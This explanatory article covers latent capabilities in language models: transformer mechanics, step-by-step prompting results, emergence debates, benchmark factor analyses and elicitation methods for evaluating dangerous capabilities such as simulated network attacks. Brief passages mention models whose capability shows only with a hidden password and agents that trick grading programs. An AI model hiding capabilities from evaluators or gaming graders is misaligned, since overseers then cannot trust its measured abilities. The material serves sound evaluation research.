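# Latent capabilities in trained neural networks: how they are elicited, and what transformer circuits reveal about them

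## What a latent capability is, and how a transformer works

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its builders do not know everything it can do. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) remarked in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that makers and users routinely discover capabilities in large models, including harmful ones, "even years after" training ends. Such a capability is latent, meaning that the trained network already supports it but ordinary use and testing do not show it. Elicitation is any procedure that aims to bring out a latent capability, whether by rewording a question or by training the network further.

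Companies and governments decide whether a model is safe to release partly based on tests, but a test shows only what the model did on that occasion. If the model failed to write a working cyberattack, the evaluator still has to judge whether the model lacks the ability or the test didn't elicit it.

### Training, fine-tuning and prompts

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. The largest version of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion weights. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and returns the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text.

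The weights start out random. In pretraining, the network reads an enormous body of text and predicts the next token at each position. An optimisation algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that the token that actually came next would have received a higher probability. A network that can translate or add is better at predicting the next token of a translated sentence or a worked sum, so it acquires many such abilities even though the objective is only to predict the next token.

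Developers usually fine-tune the model afterwards, that is, train it further on a narrower set of examples or rewards, such as good answers to instructions. Fine-tuning changes the weights, unlike a prompt, which is the text the model receives when someone uses it. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question or instruction, while a few-shot prompt puts some solved examples in front of it.

If a new prompt raises a model's score without giving away the answers, the weights must already have supported the higher score. A higher score after fine-tuning doesn't show this, because the training may have added the ability.

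### The parts of a transformer

The language models discussed here are transformers, networks that process all the tokens of a text in parallel. The first step, the embedding, replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that the network learned in training. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, which is hundreds of numbers long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

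Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers alternate. An attention layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information from earlier tokens to the current one. One product of a head's weight matrices determines which tokens it draws on, and another determines what it copies from them. An MLP layer passes the vector at each position separately through a set of simple units, typically four times as many as the vector has numbers, and adds the result to the stream. GPT-3 has 96 layers.

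In the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet", the stream at the last position begins with information about "cabinet" alone. An attention head could copy over the fact that "keys" is plural, and later layers could use it to favour "are" over "is". After the last layer, the unembedding turns the stream's vector into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

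A transformer's weights are tables of numbers, with no labels for what the network has learned. The network carries out a particular computation only when an input triggers it, so a capability can go unnoticed through a long period of use. The network also has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much computation it can do to produce each token.

### Step-by-step prompting in 2022

That limit explains a well-known example of a latent capability. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested text-davinci-002, a GPT-3-era model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions, on MultiArith, a set of multi-step arithmetic word problems. When the prompt asked for the answer directly, the model got 17.7% right. The researchers then added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write, and fed its text back with a second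 prompt that asked for the final number. The score rose to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of school mathematics problems, the same change raised the score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

The weights were the same throughout, and the added sentence contains no arithmetic. The choice of sentence also mattered. The model scored 17.5% with "By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby" in its place, and 18.8% with "Don't think. Just feel." It scored 33.8% when given eight solved examples that showed only the answers, and 93.0% when given eight that showed their working, so the added sentence had not elicited all of the model's ability.

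Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that the gain comes from getting around a limit on computation. Theoretical work has shown that a transformer cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass through its layers. Each token it writes gives it another pass, with the intermediate results now part of its input. The 17.7% was therefore a fair measure only of what the model could do without writing out its working.

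Smaller models gained little or nothing from the sentence, which fits the view that it drew on an ability the larger ones already had. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the score fell from 68.8% to 64.6% when the sentence was added. Some of the starting scores were also unreliable. In a task about whether a coin is still heads up after a series of flips, the model scored 12.8% or 53.8% without step-by-step prompting, depending only on how the researchers worded the request for a final answer. The rise from 12.8% to 91.4% therefore overstates what the reasoning contributed.

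Developers have since trained models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 to write out their reasoning without being asked, and this gap has largely closed. The length of the reasoning still matters. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments in which the same model did better on hard mathematics and science questions when it was allowed more "thinking" tokens.

### Capability, performance and propensity

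The 2022 experiment changed the model's performance, which is what a model does in a particular test. A model's capability is what it can do under stated conditions of prompting, tools, computing time and permitted training. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) compare a capability to the fragility of a wine glass. An unbroken glass is fragile because it would break if struck hard enough.

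They treat propensity, what a model tends to do, as a disposition too, and write both capability and propensity as p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given features π of the situation and properties θ of the system. For a capability, this probability varies with the difficulty of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum, whereas for a propensity it varies with the incentives and cues around the task, such as whether the prompt presents a harmful act as justified or contains hints that someone is watching.

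*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds that capabilities and propensities affect success differently. In its model, more capability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, a system might have to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5). A reckless system goes for the $500 and an overcautious one takes the $10, so both choose wrongly even if their arithmetic is perfect. Across six families of language models, capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone.

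A refusal is therefore weak evidence about capability. A model that declines to describe a chemical synthesis has shown a propensity to refuse, but the evaluator has learned little about whether its description would have been correct.

It also matters which system the claim is about. A language model with a content filter around it may never produce a harmful text that the bare model would produce readily. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to a glass in a protective box, which is as fragile as it was before. They also object to the usual practice of reporting one average score, or the worst behaviour that testers could provoke, because neither shows how behaviour changes as the task gets harder or the incentives get stronger. The objection is strong when the goal is to predict how a model will do on new tasks. But an evaluator who only needs to know whether a model can do a task at all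 can learn a lot from its best result, provided that luck and memorised answers do not explain it.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability and an absent one can start with the same low zero-shot score. The difference shows only when someone tries to raise the score. A latent capability may need very little data and computing power to surface, so people with few resources could elicit it. An absent one has to be taught, which takes more of both. To help tell the two cases apart, they propose measuring how many bits of information the model absorbs during fine-tuning.

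### What it means to have a capability

Philosophers have similarly long asked what it means for a person to have an ability they are not using. The classic answer, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), is the conditional analysis, according to which a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried.

The philosopher Keith Lehrer described a person with a pathological aversion to red sugar balls, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. This person would take one if they chose to, but they cannot bring themselves to choose it, so it seems wrong to call them able. A good golfer who misses an easy putt raises the opposite problem, because she tried and failed, yet surely has the ability to sink such putts. Defenders of the analysis can answer the golfer's case, but not Lehrer's, by distinguishing a general ability,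 which a tennis player keeps when she is miles from any court, from the specific ability to serve here and now.

The analysis has to be modified for language models, because they do not obviously try to do anything. Simply leaving out trying would make the definition too broad, since a model would then count as able to do a task if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. For example, a prompt could instruct the model to reply "57" to whatever comes next, and then ask for the sum of 23 and 34. The model would answer correctly every time without doing any addition.

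Philosophers have since developed a conditional analysis of model abilities that excludes such cases. On this account, a model can do a task if there is some set of background conditions (a prompt format, a way of sampling tokens) under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. "Trying" means only that the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at the task. A tester can check for this by altering the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, but not when "the sum of" replaces the plus sign. The tester discards the outputs that fail the check and measures the success rate among the rest.

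Refusals are then excluded from the count, as they should be. Training a model to be harmless mostly makes it attempt harmful tasks less often, and may hardly change how often it succeeds when it does attempt them. But Lehrer's case applies if the training works so well that no prompt could produce an attempt. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, but most people would hesitate to say that it can do the task.

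Cognitive scientists start from a different distinction, between competence and performance, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965. Millière and Rathkopf adapt it to machines. Competence is a system's computational capacity to meet some standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance is how closely its behaviour meets that standard in an experiment. Either can occur without the other. For example, a student who knows the material may fail an exam because of nerves, while one who doesn't know it may pass by cheating.

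Tests of language models often add a demand unrelated to the competence being tested. For example, models tend to do worse when a prompt asks which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", than when researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, a 2023 paper, suggests treating a model's probabilities as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. This works well for grammar but is harder to apply to writing a long program, where no single pair of sentences would settle whether the model can do it.

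A model might fail at a task with every prompt anyone has tried, then succeed after fine-tuning on 300 examples. The conditional analysis identifies a model with its weights and architecture, so the fine-tuned model that succeeds is a different model from the original. Under this analysis, the original could do the task if some untried prompt would have worked, and the ease of the fine-tuning is indirect evidence that one would. If no such prompt exists, the original could not do the task, even if its weights already held nearly all of the necessary computation and the training did little more than connect it to the output.

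On the competence view, the original may well have had the capability. Millière and Rathkopf describe small transformers that learned modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face). The networks developed a general method for solving the problems while memorised answers were still interfering with it, and their test scores improved only after further training removed those answers. The phrase "ideal conditions" is a problem for this view, because if those conditions may include any amount of training, a network with random weights is competent at everything it could ever learn.

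Part of the difficulty goes away if the claim states what training is allowed. An evaluator can test separately whether a model solves the task from a prompt alone and whether it does so after fine-tuning on 300 examples. Whether the second ability was latent in the original weights is still a matter of degree. To judge it, the evaluator needs evidence of how much the model learned from the 300 examples, as well as its scores before and after fine-tuning.

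## Why a model's capabilities cannot be listed in full

An evaluator can check whether a model solves a task from a prompt, or after 300 training examples, only once somebody has thought of the task. A complete list of the model's capabilities would remove the need to guess which tasks to try, but nobody can compile one by testing because there are too many possible tasks.

### Training names no skills

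Ordinary software starts from a specification, and testers can check the program against each item in it. Pretraining has no specification and instead minimises a single number, the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Translation, arithmetic and spelling all affect this same average.

Researchers can predict this number well. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, use a formula from earlier experiments for the loss of a model with W weights trained on T tokens:

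L = 1.61 + 406.4 / W^0.34 + 410.7 / T^0.28

The 1.61 stands for the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The other two terms add up to the excess loss, which comes from the model's shortcomings. With 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86, of which 0.25 is excess. If both grow tenfold, the total falls only to 1.73, but the excess halves. That drop reflects everything the larger model has newly learned, but the formula has no term for any particular skill.

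Arora and Goyal illustrate the problem with a sentence from the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A model can lower its loss by learning to work out who "they" are or by learning more about city councils, and a developer who watches only the loss cannot tell the two apart. Scholars have named thousands of language skills, and Arora and Goyal expect trained transformers to have learned many more that have no name.

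### The space of prompts

There are too many possible inputs for a tester without a specification to try them all. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, different prompts of 20 tokens. A machine running a trillion tests a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^29 of them.

Most of those prompts are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still too numerous to list. If natural text carries 1.61 units of unpredictability per token, as in the formula above, a passage has roughly e^(1.61 × 20), or 10^14, plausible continuations of 20 tokens. For 200 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph, the number is about 10^140.

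An evaluator can test a known task on a sample of its inputs. If a model correctly adds 500 randomly chosen pairs of five-digit numbers, it can very probably add most of the rest. Sampling works here because the evaluator can describe the inputs in advance and draw from them at random. It works less well when small changes of wording matter, as they did in the 2022 experiment with "Let's think step by step". *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) cites several studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically. Prompts that look equivalent to a person may not be equivalent for the model, so an evaluator cannot safely divide the 10^94 prompts into a few classes and try one from each.

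### Skills in combination

Many tasks need several skills at once, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of skills. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose five skills out of 1,000. Testing each combination once, at one per second, would take about 260,000 years.

This matters more if models can combine skills in ways that did not appear in training, as Arora and Goyal argue they can. Their theory treats language as a large collection of passages, and understanding each passage requires k randomly drawn skills. Multiple-choice questions, such as "Who feared violence?" for Winograd's sentence, measure that understanding. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on passages that require it, and its competence at a pair of skills is its success rate on passages that require both. The theory assumes that the model's errors on these questions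 closely follow its excess loss.

Suppose that the model fails on a fraction θ of M passages, each using k randomly drawn skills. The theorem limits how heavily the failures can concentrate on particular skills. A group containing a fraction α of all skills should account for about a fraction α of the skills used in the failed passages. If its skills fail β times as often as the average, it accounts for αβ instead. There are about e^(M·H) possible sets of failed passages, where H = −θ ln θ − (1−θ) ln(1−θ). The chance that any given set has this imbalance is about e^(−M·k·θ·G), where G = αβ ln β + (1−αβ) ln[(1−αβ)/(1−α)]. If kθG is larger than H, the expected number of such sets approaches zero as M grows, so almost certainly none exists. For example, if passages need eight skills each and the model fails on 10% of them, at least 80% of skills have a failure rate of no more than about 31%.

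The argument extends to combinations of skills. A tenfold increase in weights and data halves the excess loss, so the larger model fails on about 5% of passages. If the passages are joined at random, two at a time, at most 10% of the joined passages contain a failure, and each needs 16 skills, which form eight random pairs. These numbers match the earlier ones, with pairs of skills in place of single skills, so the larger model is at least as good at pairs as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase gives the same guarantee for sets of four. Such sets soon outnumber the passages in any corpus, so a model that is competent at even a tenth of them must have acquired combinations that were absent from its training data.

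The theorem relies on strong assumptions, especially that passages mix skills at random. It also doesn't identify any skills. In the example, up to a fifth of the skills could fail more than 31% of the time, and the theorem gives no way to tell which.

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested whether chatbots can combine skills in new ways. They collected 101 language skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each test they drew k skills and a topic at random and asked the model for a text on that topic that showed all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. The researchers themselves needed more than seven minutes per question when k was four. A text got full marks only if it used every skill correctly, stayed on topic, made sense and kept to the length limit. Each model had three attempts at a combination, and the best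 one counted. In a stricter version, the researchers left out the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text named it.

| Share of combinations with full marks | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
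| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

Yu and colleagues then calculated how many of the combinations could have appeared in GPT-4's training data. They estimated that a skill appears on average in at most 1.44% of sentences and a topic in at most 0.22%, and that the corpus has at most 50 billion sentences. At those rates and that size, the corpus would contain at most about 0.07 examples per combination of five skills and a topic, and 0.001 per combination of six skills and a topic. So it could have covered at most 7% of the five-skill combinations, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12% even in the stricter version. More than a third of those successes must have involved new combinations, as must nearly all of its successes with six skills.

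The estimate assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs, and it uses a public corpus in place of GPT-4's undisclosed training data. GPT-4 also graded its own texts. The researchers spot-checked the grades, and in a small trial, human graders' scores differed more from each other than their average did from GPT-4's. The six-skill result has enough margin to hold even if these assumptions are wrong by a fair amount. It means an evaluator who has tested 1,000 skills one at a time still doesn't know which combinations of them a model can manage.

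### Rare behaviour

Random sampling can estimate how often a model does something, however large the input space is. If a behaviour has probability p in each of N independent tests, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. An evaluator who never sees the behaviour in N tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that its rate is below about 3/N.

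If a behavior never appears in 10,000 tests, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Over a billion uses, a rate just under that bound would produce about 300,000 occurrences. A rate of one in a million would produce about 1,000, and 10,000 tests would miss the behavior 99% of the time. To show with the same confidence that a billion uses will produce no more than one occurrence on average, the evaluator would need three billion tests without an occurrence.

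The bound also holds only for the kind of input that the tests sampled. Ten thousand questions in English give no bound for prompts in Welsh, or for a user who spends a week looking for a prompt that works. If a model shows a capability only when the prompt contains a certain ten-letter password, ordinary tests will miss it, however many are run. Evaluators can search for such prompts, and large searches do find rare behaviour, but a search that finds nothing doesn't give a confidence level the way random sampling does. Reading the weights requires no sampling, but the number of computational paths to examine multiplies with every layer.

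### Abilities that appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that developers cannot always list a large model's capabilities by extrapolating from smaller models, which are cheaper to study. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the smaller models' scores. On some tasks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain size, and then do far better.

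Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of these jumps. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, the jumps appear in all-or-nothing measures such as exact-match accuracy, while the probabilities the same models give to the right tokens improve smoothly. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If each digit is right 50% of the time, the model scores 0.1%. At 80% per digit it scores 11%, at 90% it scores 35%, and at 99% it scores 90%. A pass mark has an even stronger effect. In an example from *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an underlying score rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, but the reported result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the mark.

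Some jumps in ability remain even with a better metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Du and colleagues, who found that some abilities appear when the pretraining loss reaches a threshold, and that this threshold remains under continuous metrics.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, disagree with both camps. They trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each size they trained hundreds of models that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes the models fell into two clusters, one that had learned a general method and one that hadn't. The share of successful models rose gradually with size. Researchers normally train one model per size, so they could see a sudden jump or a smooth rise depending on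 the seeds. The two clusters remained when the team replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

They found a similar split in a pretrained language model with half a billion weights. They reset its final attention layer and its output layer 80 times and retrained each copy on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mix, one group of copies scored near 0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and another scored at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The first group failed because it did not produce answers in the required format, so its scores are very weak evidence of how much knowledge those copies had. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) reports a related argument that some abilities appear suddenly because larger models get steadily better at using the examples and instructions in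 a prompt. In such cases, the model may have had the knowledge before the test could detect it.

Other jumps reflect a real change inside the network. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of small open models with copies saved throughout training, using ten random seeds for each size. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, some of the smaller models never succeeded. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, but at different points in training. The probability of the right token rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the later copy into the earlier one, they recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy must already have had much of the other machinery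 the task needed.

Such jumps can sometimes be predicted. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicted when abilities would appear in individual training runs of small models by watching for known internal precursors. In one test designed to mislead the method, a single precursor gave a false alarm in all ten runs where the ability could not develop, while a rule that combined several parts of the known mechanism gave none. But the method requires a named capability whose mechanism researchers already understand, so it cannot add an unknown ability to the list.

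The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers still disagree on how unpredictable these jumps are. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a position between the original two. Some jumps disappear under a better metric, while others are real in a single training run even though the odds of success change gradually with model size. Nearly all the direct evidence for this comes from small models, because few organisations could afford to train a large model hundreds of times.

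### Can a few factors replace the list?

The counting arguments treat capabilities as separate, but a model that does well on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) usually does well on others. If two or three underlying numbers determine most scores, an evaluator could measure those numbers and work out the rest without listing every capability.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models on eight kinds of benchmark, including general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores along which the models differ most. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the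 logarithm of training compute.

They then used the components to predict performance on harder tasks. With data from models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent carrying out multi-step tasks. They also predicted several supposedly emergent abilities from small models, and the benefit of step-by-step prompting for larger models. The last result suggests that an evaluator can sometimes forecast the effect of a known elicitation method before trying it.

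Three components have little to explain when there are only eight benchmarks. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) reports a harder test with 84 models and 133 benchmarks, for which 23% of the possible scores were available. Using two factors gave the best predictions of the missing scores. Scores on all the benchmarks rose with the first factor, while the second separated areas such as coding and competition mathematics. When the researchers hid half of a model's known scores, their method predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. For 27 models newer than the data used to make the predictions, it predicted the other scores from five known ones with a median error of 4.8 points.

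The median error was 4.6 points, so half the errors were larger, and the typical error varied about fortyfold between models. Predictions were worse for benchmarks with few known scores or no closely related benchmark, and for models unlike any other in the data. An evaluator looking for unexpected capabilities is likely to be interested in these cases. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that running a benchmark can still reveal where a model fails.

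It's also unclear what the main factor measures. Kearns found that on a large public leaderboard it was mostly a proxy for model size. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 recent model configurations on 12 benchmarks and found that the main factor correlated closely with release date. A simple average of a model's other scores explained 77% of the variation in benchmarks of paid professional work, and using three factors raised this to 81%. Three factors did better with linear prediction methods but worse with methods based on decision trees, so the case for extra factors is modest. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

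Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, suggests that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the main factor explained 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64% once models trained to reason appeared. But the last group contained only four models, and one factor still dominates in Zhu's larger and more recent sample.

Models do specialise on a smaller scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rates each model with a single number that predicts its scores well. It also describes a second pattern common in Anthropic's Claude models, which were strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics. On Skill-Mix, Tigerbot-70B-Chat got full marks on only 6% of two-skill combinations, against 28% for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, although it ranked above the LLaMA model on a popular leaderboard. Yu and colleagues took this as evidence that some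 developers had trained their models for the leaderboard.

The factors also come from average scores on tests that somebody chose to build. A person's general intelligence score helps predict their exam results, but it doesn't show whether they speak Portuguese. Similarly, a high general factor makes it likely that a model will do well on a new chemistry benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the model knows a particular synthesis route or will do something harmful once in a million uses. If every score comes from ordinary prompting, the factors predict how the model will perform under ordinary prompting, which may be well below what its weights support.

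The factors are most useful to an evaluator for deciding what to investigate. If a model does well in related subjects but scores 40 points below its predicted score on one benchmark, it may lack a specific skill, or the test may have failed to elicit it. Retesting with better prompts, suitable tools or more computing time can help show which.

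## Testing with prompts, tools and more computing time

A retest of this kind keeps the model's weights fixed and changes the prompt, the tools or the computing time. Testers usually start with the changes that take the least work. Rewording a prompt takes minutes, while reading the records of long runs can take a team weeks.

### Writing down the claim

To be testable, a claim about a model's capability must state the task, the threshold for success, the resources the model may use, and the kind of user whose effort the tester is trying to match. For example, the vague claim that a model can hack could be replaced with the claim that it can take over a copy of a particular company network in at least one of ten attempts. Each attempt would allow a command line and 100 million tokens but no internet access, and a skilled engineer would spend two weeks preparing the prompts and software before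 the attempts began.

A claim about what a model can do should specify the engineer, because different people would put different amounts of work into the same model. A tester worried about casual misuse of a public chatbot should spend an afternoon trying prompts on the public version, with its filters on. If the worry is that a well-funded group will steal the weights, the tester should assume months of work and no filters. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, recommends giving outside testers at least a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse, with the filters off.

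A written claim also shows what the test leaves out. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, limits its example protocol to risks from autonomous systems and warns that the protocol would not catch other important risks.

### Instructions and worked examples

Testers can start by varying the prompt, changing the wording of the instruction, the answer format, the number of worked examples, and whether the model is told to reason before it answers. This can reveal that the model misinterpreted the question, or gave a correct answer in a form that the grading program rejected.

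Good prompting is also the baseline for more elaborate methods. *To Train or To Game*, a commentary on a benchmark in which AI agents try to improve other models by training them, points out that prompting with worked examples alone scored 18.1%, without any training. By that comparison, the agents did only slightly better than a good prompt.

Trying many prompts and reporting the best score can overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model gets half of all questions right whatever the wording, and a tester tries 20 wordings on 100 questions. Each score will typically differ from 50% by about five points through luck. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 59% on average. The tester can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the score on another. Once new wordings stop raising the score on fresh questions, more rewording is unlikely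 to help.

### Tools and an agent program

Next, the tester gives the model tools and an agent program, ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. The model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model decides what to do next. This lets the model run its code, read the error messages and fix the code, which it can't do when it has to write a long program in one go. The test therefore now covers planning and recovery from mistakes.

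METR (2024) recommends that the model at least be able to reason in writing, use a command line and see the output, and keep track of tasks too long to fit in its input. Its checklist also includes a web browser and a code interpreter for many tasks.

Giving a model tools changes what a test shows about it. A model that multiplies two 30-digit numbers by writing a short program has shown that it can program, but perhaps not that it can multiply. A tester who cares about the result will count this as a success, while one who is studying arithmetic will take the interpreter away. Testers can reasonably stop refining an agent program when a second one, designed independently, gives about the same score and the remaining errors are not caused by the software.

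### The token budget

An agent's computing time is usually counted in tokens. A larger token budget lets the agent try more ideas and backtrack when one fails, so a low score may only mean that the run ended too soon.

For this reason, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports models' progress against the number of tokens they use. In April 2026 it tested models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16. AISI plotted the average number of steps completed against tokens used, up to 100 million. If a model's curve is still rising where such a plot ends, the token limit has held down its score. The averages beyond 10 million tokens are less certain for three of the models, because AISI ran them 15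 times up to 10 million tokens but only five times up to 100 million.

AISI also measured the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need for them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's estimate that the length of task models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, "given a 2.5M token limit". The attack simulation allowed 40 times as many tokens, so the two results show what models could do with very different resources.

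Whether AI agents or human experts score higher can depend on how much time they have. In 2024, METR tested both on machine learning research problems. With two hours each in total, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With 32 hours each in total, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

Some agents don't use their full budget. In one experiment, agents had to learn another model's preferences from a limited number of its judgments. Simple changes, including a better prompt, roughly doubled the score at every budget. The improved agents learned more from each judgment and worked much longer before stopping.

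The tester can stop raising the budget when the curve flattens, or when a run costs more than the person named in the claim could pay. The tester decides separately how many times to repeat a run. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where an estimate is precise or stable enough.

### Taking many attempts

Because the choice of each token is partly random, a model may fail a task on one attempt and solve it on the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

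pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2%, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so pass@100 is about 87%. A tester who made one attempt would most likely conclude that the model could not do the task.

The best of many attempts is the relevant measure when failed attempts cost little and successes are easy to recognise. A computer can check a formal proof, and an attacker knows at once whether a piece of code has broken into a system. If each attempt costs $1 and succeeds 2% of the time, a success costs $50 on average. For a scientific breakthrough, any success rate above zero may be enough.

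Pass@k overstates a model's performance when nobody can tell which answer is right. A person who receives 100 medical diagnoses, two of them correct, is no better off. It also overstates performance when a failure raises an alarm or does damage, since there may be no second attempt. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing gives a pass@10 of 94%. For tasks without an outside check, the checklist mentions weaker techniques such as self-consistency, which takes the model's most frequent answer.

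Two models with the same average success rate on a set of tasks can have very different pass@k. A model with a 2% chance of solving each of 100 tasks will solve about 87 of them if it gets 100 attempts at each. A model that always solves two of the tasks and never solves the other 98 has the same average, but it will still solve only two. Attempts may also fail for a shared reason, such as an ambiguous instruction, and repeating them then does little to show how the model would perform with a clearer one.

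A model can solve many more tasks occasionally than it can reliably. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reports that, of 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. According to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, the OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 short challenges at least once. On a separate set of longer attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%.

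The number of attempts a tester needs depends on the claim being tested. After 100 failures and no successes, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3%. That would be enough for a claim about someone who can try five times, but an attacker who can try 10,000 times could still succeed hundreds of times.

### Reading the transcripts

The tester then reads what the model wrote and did in the failed attempts. METR's guidelines divide failures into real ones, which come from a lack of the ability under test, and spurious ones, which a developer or user could fix fairly easily. For example, an agent may refuse the task, reach a limit on how fast it can send requests, or get stuck on a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

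Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and 30 of the 60 failures are spurious. Its score without those obstacles could be anywhere from 40% to 70%, because it might have failed some or all of those 30 tasks later anyway. The tester can narrow the range by removing the obstacles and rerunning those tasks. The tester can also lower a score if transcripts show that the model found the answer online or tricked the grading program.

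METR estimated that a small, experienced team could carry out its elicitation procedure within a month, but warned that finding and correcting failures might take a lot of labour. It described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not confirmed experimentally that the two kinds of failure are distinct.

The best time to stop improving the test setup is when nearly all the remaining failures come from limits in the skill being tested. Testers sometimes run out of time first. When METR evaluated OpenAI's o1 models, small improvements to the agent program raised performance substantially. Many fixable failures still remained when the evaluation ended, so METR could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do.

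### How large the elicitation gap is

METR (2024) tried to measure how much this work adds. It compared three versions of GPT-4 (the raw pretrained model, the first public release and the June 2023 update) and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, using several agent programs. It left out GPT-4 Turbo, which probably came from a different pretrained model, because a better score could have come from the pretraining.

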